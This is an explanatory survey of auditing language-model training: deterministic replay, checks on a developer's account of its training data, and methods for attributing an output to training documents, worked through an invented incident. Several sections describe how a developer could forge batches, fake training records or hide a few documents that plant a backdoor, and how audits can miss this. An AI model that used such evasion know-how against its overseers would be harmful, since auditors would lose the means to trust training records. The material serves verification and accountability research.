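Developers already run large-scale training deterministically on the same setup. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, say that the 5 per cent saving from DASH matches their experience training on thousands of GPUs. There is much less evidence that a large run can be repeated exactly on different hardware. OPEN-1B has a fifth as many parameters as the invented model and was trained on 48 GPUs. CertiSum's longest test used an 8-billion-parameter model, but its 200 steps covered only 3.3 million tokens, less than a single step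 of the invented run.

The slowdown may also grow with the size of the cluster. In the OPEN-1B tests, combining gradients between machines in a fixed order took 13 per cent longer than with standard software on two machines, 59 per cent longer on four and 3.5 times as long on six. Some of that increase arose because the machines had a slow network and because six is not a power of two, which makes it harder to combine gradients in pairs. The slowdown on thousands of machines can't be predicted from these measurements.

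Mixture-of-experts models are harder to reproduce because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which then receives a different gradient. DeepSeek's kernels avoid this problem when the setup stays the same. The OPEN-1B and CertiSum training tests did not use mixture-of-experts models, so they don't show whether such a model can be reproduced on other hardware.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than pre-training because the model writes part of its own training data. The model answers a question, then a program or another model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If one token changes in a rerun, the rest of the answer may change, which can change the score and the next update to the weights. After a few steps, the rerun may be training on different text from the original.

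The software that generates the answers also usually differs from the software that trains on them, so the two may give the same token slightly different probabilities. Rhyner and colleagues tested whether CertiSum kept answers the same across setups. They generated answers to 32 questions one at a time on a single GPU, then again in batches of four on four GPUs. All 32 answers matched with CertiSum, compared with 25 using 16-bit numbers in deterministic mode and none using the inexact 4-bit version. They argue that a reinforcement learning system would have to use CertiSum for both generation and training, but they didn't test it on a reinforcement learning run.

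A developer can avoid much of the problem by logging every generated answer and its score. Investigators could then feed the recorded answers to the training software, but they would recover the exact weights only if that software were deterministic. They also could not use the log to learn what would have happened if the developer had left out some documents, because a model trained without those documents would have written different answers.

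## Checking a developer's account of how a model was trained

Investigators who rerun training have to start from what the developer gives them. Suppose the developer in the invented case hands over its 100 saved states and a list of 400 million documents, and the documents with the bad safety advice are not on the list. The model may never have seen them, or someone may have deleted them from the list after the incident. Hashes don't settle this, because a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. The investigators need to know whether training on the listed documents, in the stated order, produces the saved weights.

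### Finding the first state where two runs differ

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a procedure for a client who has paid a company to train a model and suspects the company of cheating. An auditor repeats the training as specified. If the auditor gets a different model, a judge with little computing power decides whether the company or the auditor is right.

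During training, the company saves the weights at regular intervals and hashes them. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing these hashes in pairs and repeating this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any of the saved weights changes the root. The auditor builds a tree from its own run, and if the two roots match, so do all the saved weights. If the roots differ, the two sides work down the tree, comparing one hash at each level.

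Suppose the real run in the invented case used the undeclared documents at step 41,250, and an auditor repeats the run with only the declared ones. The saved states match up to the 41st, from step 41,000, and differ from the 42nd onwards. A tree for 100 states has room for 128, so finding the first mismatch takes seven comparisons after the roots are compared.

| States under the compared hash | Match? | First difference lies in |
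|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | No | 1 to 64 |
| 1 to 32 | Yes | 33 to 64 |
| 33 to 48 | No | 33 to 48 |
| 33 to 40 | Yes | 41 to 48 |
| 41 to 44 | No | 41 to 44 |
| 41 to 42 | No | 41 to 42 |
| 41 | Yes | 42 |

The judge loads state 41, repeats 1,000 steps with the declared documents, and checks which side's state 42 matches the result. That takes 133 GPU-hours at ordinary speed. A company that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

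*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute further. Both sides rerun the disputed stretch of training, saving checkpoints more often, until they find the first step where their results differ. They then follow much the same procedure that Yao and colleagues use for disputed activations, and the judge repeats only one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The judge reaches the right result as long as one side is honest.

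The search is cheap, but the auditor must first repeat the whole run, which would take 13,300 GPU-hours in the invented case.

### Sharing rounding decisions

Comparing hashes works only if repeating the same training run gives results that are identical to the last bit. OPEN-1B achieved this by fixing the order of every addition. Srivastava and colleagues instead had the company compute in 64-bit numbers, round to 32 bits after each layer, and log which way it rounded.

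In a simplified example where chips round to one decimal place, the company's chip computes 0.34999 and rounds down to 0.3, while the auditor's computes 0.35001 and rounds up to 0.4. If the company logs "down", the auditor also rounds down and gets 0.3. But always copying the direction would create new mismatches. If the company's chip computes 0.30001 and the auditor's computes 0.29999, both normally round to 0.3, but rounding down would give the auditor 0.2. The company therefore logs a direction only for values near the midpoint between two rounded values, and logs "ignore" for the rest.

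Besides fine-tuning GPT-2, the researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters. For both models, the weights matched exactly between every pair of the three NVIDIA GPUs (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti).

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24 s | 8 s |
| Training with the log | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's rerun | 31 s | 13.5 s |
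| Compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |

The size of the log is the main obstacle to auditing larger models. Each GPT-2 training step covered 512 tokens, so the log took about 39 KB per token. At that rate, the log for the invented run's 400 billion tokens would take about 16,000 TB, and an 8-billion-parameter model would need more per token than GPT-2. But the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, so nearly all of the log went unused.

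A newer method needs no log. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how three generations of NVIDIA chips add and round when they multiply matrices, and reproduced the results exactly on an ordinary processor. Investigators need to know only which chip did the multiplication, so the method could help even if the developer made no preparations. But it covers only matrix multiplication, so if other parts of the training step added numbers in an order that depended on timing, investigators still couldn't reproduce the whole step exactly.

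### Rerunning a sample of the training

Investigators who can't afford to repeat the whole training run can check parts of it. In proof-of-learning, which dates from 2021, a developer saves a transcript of the settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. A verifier then repeats some stretches of the training and accepts small differences from the saved weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that the method was meant to prove ownership of a model, since only whoever trained it should have such a transcript.

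The original method concentrated on the stretches where the weights changed most, and later researchers found ways to fool it. Choosing stretches at random is harder to evade, provided that the developer has committed to its records before anyone draws the sample. If $F$ of $N$ stretches are false and investigators check $s$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P=1-\binom{N-F}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}$$

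In the invented case there are 100 stretches, and checking ten at random takes 1,330 GPU-hours. If ten are false, the investigators have a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only the stretch containing step 41,250 is false, the chance is 10 per cent. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a developer that made up much of its history than one that hid a few documents.

An auditor may be able to use the training records to choose which steps to check. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, ranked the steps of fine-tuning runs by how unusual the reported changes in loss and weights were. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 15 per cent of steps ranked most unusual included 9 of 15 where the researchers had raised the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 where they had skipped the update. On a smaller model, audits that used the ranking took 49 and 67 per cent less time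 for two sets of altered learning rates, but 38 per cent more for skipped updates. A few undeclared documents in a batch of 4,000 might not make the reported changes look unusual.

Checking records can't replace rerunning parts of the training, because the developer writes the records and could falsify them. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tried to detect fabricated training runs from their gradient statistics. When the fabricated runs copied statistics from genuine training, none of the detectors could tell them from honest runs, and only repeating some of the training steps exposed them. The models had at most about 500,000 parameters, but copied statistics would be no easier to recognise in a larger model.

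### Testing whether the model has just seen its data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) poses a harder problem than proving ownership of a model. It defines a proof-of-training-data as any procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The procedure has to work even if the developer is willing to use more computing power to deceive the verifier than it used for the original training.

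Their main test relies on the fact that a model does slightly better, for a while, on text it has just trained on. For a document $d$ and saved weights $W$, they measure

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on held-out documents}-\text{loss on }d$$

If the developer's account is true, $M$ should jump between the checkpoint before the model trained on $d$ and the one after. The researchers saw this pattern in GPT-2 and in other language models with up to 1 billion parameters. Testing 1 per cent of the documents takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as training, or roughly 170 GPU-hours in the invented case.

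The test detected checkpoints that the researchers had made by blending other checkpoints, and training histories spliced together from two runs. It also detected when a run had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data declared for a stretch of training. It can't detect extra documents that the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier can detect them by repeating the affected stretch, but has to pick the right one, and Choi and colleagues say that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape their checks. Donaghy and colleagues consider this a serious weakness because a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

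The investigators in the invented case have the advantage of knowing what kind of document they are looking for. If they have the text of the bad safety advice, they can compute $M$ for those documents at all 100 saved states. If $M$ jumps at state 42 for those documents but not for similar held-out ones, that would suggest that the model trained on the bad advice between steps 41,000 and 42,000. The values for trained and untrained documents overlap, so one document would be weak evidence and several dozen would be much stronger.

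Choi and colleagues also propose a precaution that would make it much harder to edit the list of training documents afterwards. Before training, the developer computes the random seed from the hashes of all the documents, and the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Deleting one document from the list would change the seed and produce a completely different order, which would not match the saved checkpoints. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because much of the data is generated during training.

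### Data forging

A dishonest developer could also keep the true checkpoints and lie about the batches used between them. In data forging, the developer replaces a batch that contains a problematic document with another batch and claims that this one produced the same update. A verifier who repeats the step with the false batch gets slightly different weights, which the developer blames on rounding.

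A verifier can check a developer's account by rerunning the training only if they tolerate some difference between the resulting weights and the reported ones. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which deterministic reruns of a small image model's training matched exactly on the same type of GPU, but produced weights that differed by about $10^{-6}$ on another type. A verifier who required a perfect match would reject an honest developer that used different hardware, but accepting differences up to $10^{-6}$ would also let through any forged batch whose error is smaller than that.

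Known forging methods rarely reduce the error to the size of rounding differences. When Suliman and colleagues replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest rounding difference with 32-bit numbers, and about 100 times with bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. Replacing one example out of 100 in bfloat16 was harder to detect because the error was sometimes no larger than the rounding difference, depending on the example and the stage of training.

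That last result matters most for the invented case, where the developer would need to replace only a few of about 4,000 documents, and only once, because the model saw each document a single time. But these experiments used models with fewer than 6 million parameters, so they don't show how well forging would work on a model with 8 billion. Investigators should measure the rounding differences between the types of chip involved before they set a tolerance.

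If a replay is exact, a developer can't blame a mismatch on rounding, so a forged batch would have to produce exactly the same weights as the real one. Suliman and colleagues proved that, for simple, fully connected networks, no two single examples can have the same gradient, although two different larger batches can if the inputs may take any numerical value. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such a batch made up of valid images, and the researchers suspect that it can't be done in practice. Their proofs don't cover language models.

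### What a perfect replay leaves open

If investigators replay the stretch from state 41 to state 42 and get the same bits, they can be confident that the declared batches produced that change, but they learn nothing about the other 99 stretches. Even a replay of the whole run would use starting weights supplied by the developer. If those weights came from earlier training on undeclared documents and only looked random, every later step could still replay perfectly. Deriving the starting weights from an agreed seed would prevent this. Investigators also have to compare the final hash with that of the weights in service on 3 March, in case the developer trained the model further after the declared run.

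Processing that took place before training is harder to check. Developers filter and rewrite documents, and some use other models to generate training text. Suppose such a model read the bad safety advice and wrote new articles based on it. The list would include the articles but not the original documents, and every training step would still replay exactly. A replay starts from the finished training text, so to discover where the articles came from, investigators would also need the raw sources, the processing code and the records of any model that wrote or selected text.

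### When the developer will not show the weights

All these checks require access to the checkpoints, which a developer may refuse to give. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. The developer commits to hashes during fine-tuning. The client later picks small blocks of the computation, each covering a few layers and a few steps, and the secure hardware repeats them and reports only whether the results match. The comparison allows for rounding differences, so some forgery may still be possible.

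A cryptographic proof would avoid both the tolerance and the rerun. The developer produces a short mathematical certificate showing that it carried out a computation correctly, and anyone can check the certificate quickly without seeing the weights. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the certificate takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself. For the invented training run, that would be at least 133 million GPU-hours, or a year and a half on 10,000 GPUs.

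Newer systems are faster mainly because they prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove only a finished model's score on texts an auditor chooses, not how it was trained. They also list the computing resources needed by Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves complete training steps.

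| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 882 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of training a small set of added weights | Language model | 17 to 31 s, depending on the size of the added set |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 s |
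| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 s |

The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separately measured operations. They exclude a one-off commitment to the weights, which took another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. Such a proof can't show how the developer arrived at the weights, but the score it verifies can be the loss on a particular document, which Choi and colleagues' test uses. With proofs for states 41 and 42, the inquiry could look for a sudden change in loss on the suspected documents without seeing the weights.

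## What it means for training data to have shaped an output

The investigators in the invented case may be able to prove that the documents with the bad safety advice went into training at step 41,250. That alone doesn't show that they had anything to do with the answer of 3 March. Someone who blames the documents could mean that the answer resembles them, that it repeats some of their wording, or that the assistant would have answered differently without them. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

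### Resemblance, repetition and causation

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a source that supports an output from a training source that influenced the model to produce it. A safety manual published after training may support an answer it can't have caused. A training document on an unrelated subject can also influence an output.

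Repetition is the easiest of the three to check. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of the open OLMo models, which for one model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool sorts every position in the training text in advance by the text that follows it. It can then look up a passage much as one looks up a word in a dictionary, and the closest matches are next to where the passage would fall in the sorted list. For each starting position in an answer, one search finds the longest stretch from that position that appears word for word in the training data.

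OLMoTrace then keeps the longest and most unusual stretches and retrieves up to ten excerpts for each. For the 200-token answer in the invented case, it would keep ten stretches and retrieve at most 100 excerpts. OLMoTrace takes an average of 4.46 seconds for answers of about 458 tokens.

The tool's developers warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the output. A stock phrase may match documents that had no effect on it, and the search can miss the true source because one changed word ends a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Longer snippets broke into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

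Even a long exact match between an output and a training document is weak evidence that the document caused the output. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens that it could complete word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40 per cent of them. They traced some of these passages and found near-copies in the training data every time. A much stricter filter, which deleted any window that shared five tokens in a row with a passage, reduced the figure to about 1 per cent. The passages the model could still complete were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

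So even if a search in the invented case finds the dangerous sentence in one document, the model might have written it without that document. The match identifies a document that may have shaped the output, but investigators still need to find out what the model would have done without it.

### Counterfactual influence

Let $D$ be the training data, $\theta(D)$ the model that results from it, and $m$ some measurement of the model, such as how often it gives the dangerous instruction. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define the influence of one example $z$ as

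$$\mathrm{Inf}(z)=m(\theta(D))-m(\theta(D\setminus z))$$

where $D\setminus z$ is the training data without $z$. For a group of examples $G$, investigators remove all of them at once. Because training is random, they usually want the average over seeds, written $\xi$:

$$\mathrm{Inf}(G)=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[m(\theta(D,\xi))\big]-\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[m(\theta(D\setminus G,\xi))\big]$$

If models trained with the documents containing bad safety advice gave the dangerous instruction 6 per cent of the time on average, and models trained without them did so 1 per cent of the time, the influence of those documents would be 5 percentage points. The influence of a group of documents can differ from the sum of its members' influences. In some cases, removing any single document changes nothing, even though removing the whole group would.

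### Choices that change the answer

The formula doesn't specify what to measure. In the invented case, it could be the probability of the exact answer, the share of sampled answers that contain the dangerous instruction, or a general tendency to give unsafe advice. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring influence on one particular output favours training texts that merely look like it. They instead measure influence on a pattern in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil".

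The choice of scale can also change which documents appear to matter more. Suppose removing one group of documents lowers the probability of a dangerous reply to one question from 0.999 to 0.99, and removing another group lowers the probability of a dangerous reply to a second question from 0.50 to 0.47. The second group matters more when measured by the change in probability. But the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall by 2.3 for the first question and only 0.12 for the second, so the first group matters more on that scale.

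Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* how much the choice between the ordinary loss and log-odds can matter to methods that estimate influence from gradients. They taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. One such document ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with the ordinary loss and first with log-odds. It ranked low with the ordinary loss because that loss gives almost no weight to tokens that the model already predicts with confidence.

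Investigators also have to specify what, if anything, replaces the documents. Deleting them tests what would have happened if the developer had filtered them out. Replacing the bad advice with good advice is a different experiment and may have a much larger effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples that seemed to have the most influence on whether four open models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, but rewriting their responses shifted the behaviour strongly in the intended direction.

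*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap with image classifiers. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images out of 50,000 was enough to make the classifier wrong. Mislabelling 35 training images instead had the same effect.

Deleting data also changes the proportions of what is left. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. Removing some of the web text improved their arithmetic, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the mixture from 50 to 57.1 per cent, so the removed text may not have been harmful.

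The last choice is the stage of training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, a 2024 paper, criticises methods that use only the final model, because they can't separate an example's effect in pre-training from its effect in fine-tuning. In the invented case, the model read each document once, so nothing before step 41,250 depended on the bad advice. Investigators can load the state from step 41,000 and repeat the remaining 59,000 steps without the documents that contain it, keeping the rest in the same order. That takes about 7,850 GPU-hours, compared with 13,300 for a complete run.

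In reinforcement learning, a training example can change the answers that the model later trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, a 2026 paper, counts any such change as part of the example's influence. An investigator who holds the logged answers fixed leaves out that change and so measures a different quantity.

### Measuring influence by retraining

The most direct method, leave-one-out, is to remove one document, train again and compare the two models. *LoRIF* (2026) did this with GPT-2 small for 50 training examples. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, 2,550 runs in total. Retraining just once for each of the 400 million documents in the invented case would take 5.3 trillion GPU-hours, or about 600 years on a million GPUs.

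Datamodels take a different approach. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For each test image they then fitted a linear formula:

$$\text{predicted output}=w_0+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{subset}}w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ estimates how much training image $i$ adds to the output, averaged over many different selections of the other images. On new random subsets, the predictions had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the average outputs of retrained models. The researchers trained the 300,000 models once and only have to evaluate them again for each new test image. Training took 17 seconds per model, or about 1,400 GPU-hours in total.

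That is six runs per training image. At the same ratio, the invented case would need 2.4 billion runs on half the data, or 16 trillion GPU-hours. Datamodels become more realistic if investigators treat whole sources, such as individual websites, as the units. With 1,000 sources, six runs per source would take about 40 million GPU-hours.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint reward among players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, apply them to training data, partly with a view to paying people for theirs. For $n$ documents and a score $V$, the value of document $i$ is

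$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum runs over every selection $S$ of the other documents. Ghorbani and Zou show that, up to a constant factor, only this formula meets three fairness conditions. A document that never changes the score gets a value of zero, two documents that always contribute equally get the same value, and a document's value for the sum of two scores is the sum of its values for each.

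Suppose a model gives the dangerous instruction 6 per cent of the time when trained on document groups A and B, 1 per cent when trained on only A, and never when trained on only B or neither. Leave-one-out assigns 6 points to A and 5 to B, a total of 11, although the two groups together raise the rate by only 6. The Shapley value of A is the average of what it adds alone (1 point) and what it adds to B (6 points), or 3.5. B gets 2.5, so the two values sum to 6. Investigators might prefer the Shapley values for dividing responsibility, but removing A would still lower the rate by 6 points.

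An exact calculation requires training a model on every possible selection of documents. Ghorbani and Zou approximate it by adding documents one at a time in a random order, retraining the model after each addition, and averaging over many orders. They can stop partway through an order once adding more documents hardly changes the score.

| Measurement in the invented case | Training runs | GPU-hours |
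|---|---|---|
| One suspected group, one run with it and one without | 2 | 26,600 |
| Leave-one-out, one run per document | 400 million | 5.3 trillion |
| Datamodels, six half-size runs per document | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion |
| Shapley values, one random order without stopping early | 400 million, half-size on average | 2.7 trillion |
| Shapley values, exact | about $10^{120{,}000{,}000}$ | Impossible |

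Only the first row is affordable, and it requires investigators to have a suspect already.

### How many runs it takes

Two runs are rarely enough, because results also vary with the seed. Suppose that removing the bad safety advice shifts the rate of dangerous answers by half of the standard deviation between seeds. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, investigators need

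$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.5^2}\approx 63$$

runs with the documents and 63 without. At 13,300 GPU-hours each, the 126 runs take 1.7 million GPU-hours. The number grows with the inverse square of the shift, so if a single document moved the rate by a hundredth of a standard deviation, detecting it would take about 157,000 runs on each side. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think this is why leave-one-out experiments so often seem to contradict estimates of influence. In their words, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy".

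Investigators can reduce the noise by giving both runs in a pair the same starting weights and batches, as *LoRIF* did. If the results within pairs correlated at 0.8, about 15 pairs would be enough. But in Chang and colleagues' comparison, reruns with the same seed agreed only slightly more than reruns with different seeds, so pairing may not reduce the number of runs needed by much unless the training software is deterministic.

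The amount of noise depends on the task. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained models on random subsets of data and compared the variance due to seeds with the variance due to the choice of subset. The ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 on encyclopaedia text and 0.19 for a language model that classified sentence pairs. With a ratio of $\lambda$ and $R$ runs per subset, even a perfect prediction of the average result would correlate with the measured one at only

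$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

For the image classifier, that is 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 it is already 0.85 with one.

Rare behaviour may be noisier than these figures suggest. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds agreed less reliably on infrequent words than on common ones, although larger models came to agree faster late in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that results on some tasks fall into two clusters, and that a sudden jump in ability at a certain model size can reflect a gradual change in how many seeds succeed. Reinforcement learning runs also vary. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), three runs with identical settings all learned the behaviour under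 study, but its strength was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7.

### Effects that an average hides

Suppose that in the invented case, models give the dangerous instruction 2 per cent of the time on average, whether or not the suspected documents are in the training data. Every training run without the documents might produce a model with a rate close to 2 per cent, while nine in ten runs with them might produce a rate of zero and the tenth a rate of 20 per cent. The documents would then have no effect on the average rate, but they would create a one-in-ten chance of a far more dangerous model.

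Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define an example's influence as any chosen difference between the distribution of results from training runs that include it and the distribution from runs that don't. The difference can be in the mean, the variance, or a distance between the whole distributions. In a small curve-fitting task, the example whose removal changed the distribution most was not the one whose removal moved the mean most. Removing it left the mean roughly the same but made the models disagree sharply.

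Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, define influence by how easily someone could tell from the results whether a model had trained on the data. Their measure, $\mu$, is the distance between two bell curves in standard deviations, so the half-deviation shift above has a $\mu$ of 0.5. With that shift, someone who saw the result of one run, and had thought both possibilities equally likely, would guess correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Panda and colleagues say that measuring $\mu$ directly takes hundreds of retrainings.

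### One deployed model or its recipe

An average over seeds describes a training recipe, meaning the data, code and settings, but the customer in the invented case used one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any prediction $\hat f$ about a retrained model's output $f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

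A better attribution method can shrink the first part but not the second, which comes from the randomness of training. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore call the second part unattributable to data. If the March model gave the dangerous instruction 6 per cent of the time, and models trained on the same documents with other seeds averaged 2 per cent, the extra 4 percentage points would come from the randomness of that run, and no list of documents would explain them.

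Ilyas and Engstrom propose fixing the starting weights, the data order and every other source of randomness. The output then depends only on the data, so a document's effect on that specific model is exactly defined. But the effect may not be the same in other runs. When Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of training text by influence in runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings were nearly uncorrelated, with correlations from −0.01 to 0.09.

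The influence of whole categories of data was much more consistent. In every run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among the most influential blocks, both helpful and harmful. The model solved none of 200 test problems after all the worked examples were deleted partway through training, but an average of 148 after the same amount of text was deleted at random. These models had at most 152 million parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones.

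Random deletions are also a useful precaution in an inquiry. Suppose the investigators retrain from step 41,000 without the bad safety advice, change nothing else, and the rate falls from 6 to 1 per cent. Removing the documents made a difference to this model, but any other change to the same batch might have done so too. If removing the same number of unrelated documents also brings the rate down to about 1 per cent, the fall is weak evidence of what the bad advice taught the model. One run without the suspected documents and ten with random deletions would take about 86,000 GPU-hours, assuming the software can repeat the original run exactly.

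Which experiment to run depends on the question. If the developer is accused of carelessness for including the documents, the average over seeds and the risk of an unusually bad run matter most, because nobody could have known in advance how one seed would turn out. If a customer wants to know why the assistant gave that answer on 3 March, the question is about a single model, and 126 runs with other seeds would not answer it.

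## Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining can test a suspected group of documents, but investigators who don't yet suspect particular documents need another way to search the training data. Most attribution methods use the existing model to calculate how its response would change if one training example counted slightly less. One pass over the training data can then score every document. These scores are only estimates of counterfactual influence, and some are poor.

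### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the influence function to machine learning from robust statistics, which studies how strongly single data points can distort a result. For example, suppose a model with one weight, $\theta$, is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. Training minimizes the average loss, which sets $\theta$ to the mean, 4. Removing the 10 and retraining gives $\theta = 2$, a shift of −2.

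The influence function estimates that shift without training again. The derivation here follows Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Give one example $z$ an importance of $1+\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon=0$ is the original training and $\varepsilon=-1$ is removal. With $N$ examples, training now minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)+\frac{\varepsilon}{N}L(z,\theta)$$

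At $\theta=4$, the gradients of the four losses cancel out. Changing $\varepsilon$ upsets that balance, and $\theta$ has to move until the gradients cancel again. How far it moves depends on the curvature $H$, which is how fast the gradient of the average loss changes as $\theta$ changes. If it changes quickly, a small move restores the balance. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$\theta(\varepsilon)\approx\theta^*-\frac{\varepsilon}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

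where $\theta^*$ is the original optimum and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss. Setting $\varepsilon=-1$ gives the estimate for removal. For the number 10, the gradient is $4-10=-6$ and the curvature is 1, so the predicted shift is $\tfrac14\times1\times(-6)=-1.5$.

An inquiry cares about some measurement $m$ of the model, such as the log-probability of the dangerous answer, more than about the weights themselves. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of $m$ gives

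$$m(\theta(D\setminus z))-m(\theta(D))\approx\frac1N\,\nabla m^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The influence of $z$, as defined earlier, is this change with the sign reversed.

The prediction of −1.5 falls short of −2 because the formula assumes that the effect of a tiny change in importance scales proportionally up to complete removal. The true shift is −6 divided by 3, the count of numbers left, while the formula divides by 4. The difference would be negligible when removing one of 400 million numbers, but it matters again when investigators remove a large share of the data. For example, if they remove both 3 and 10, the formula adds 0.25 and −1.5 to get −1.25, while the true shift is −2.5.

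### Where large networks depart from the formula

The derivation assumes that training has a single best result and reaches it. Suppose the model for the four numbers used the sum of two weights, $a+b$. Then any pair that adds up to 4, such as 1 and 3 or 2 and 2, would fit equally well. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula divides by zero. Large networks have many such directions. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, at a point where the gradients don't cancel and the curvature can be negative.

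*Steering by Influence* (2026) describes two standard repairs. Researchers first replace the true curvature with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which they compute from how the model's outputs respond to each weight. The curvature in this matrix is never negative for the usual loss, but it can be zero in some directions, so they add a small constant, called damping, to make it positive in every direction.

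*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the repaired formula estimates only the small adjustment a finished model would make if one example counted less, while penalties kept its weights and its outputs on the training data near their present values. A model trained from scratch without the example could differ much more from the finished model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), therefore expect the method to miss cases in which training reorganised the model's internal workings.

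The formula uses only the final weights, so it also ignores the order of training. A document used at step 41,250 gets the same score as an identical one used at step 99,000. Bae and colleagues point out that the finished model may no longer be optimal for its early data, because later training can overwrite what it learned from that data.

### Making the curvature affordable

For the invented model, $H$ would be a table with a row and a column for each of the 8 billion weights. It would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries and take up 128 exabytes at 2 bytes per entry (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Older methods avoided storing the table by approximating the product $H^{-1}\nabla m$ in small steps, possibly thousands of them, each taking about as much computation as a gradient.

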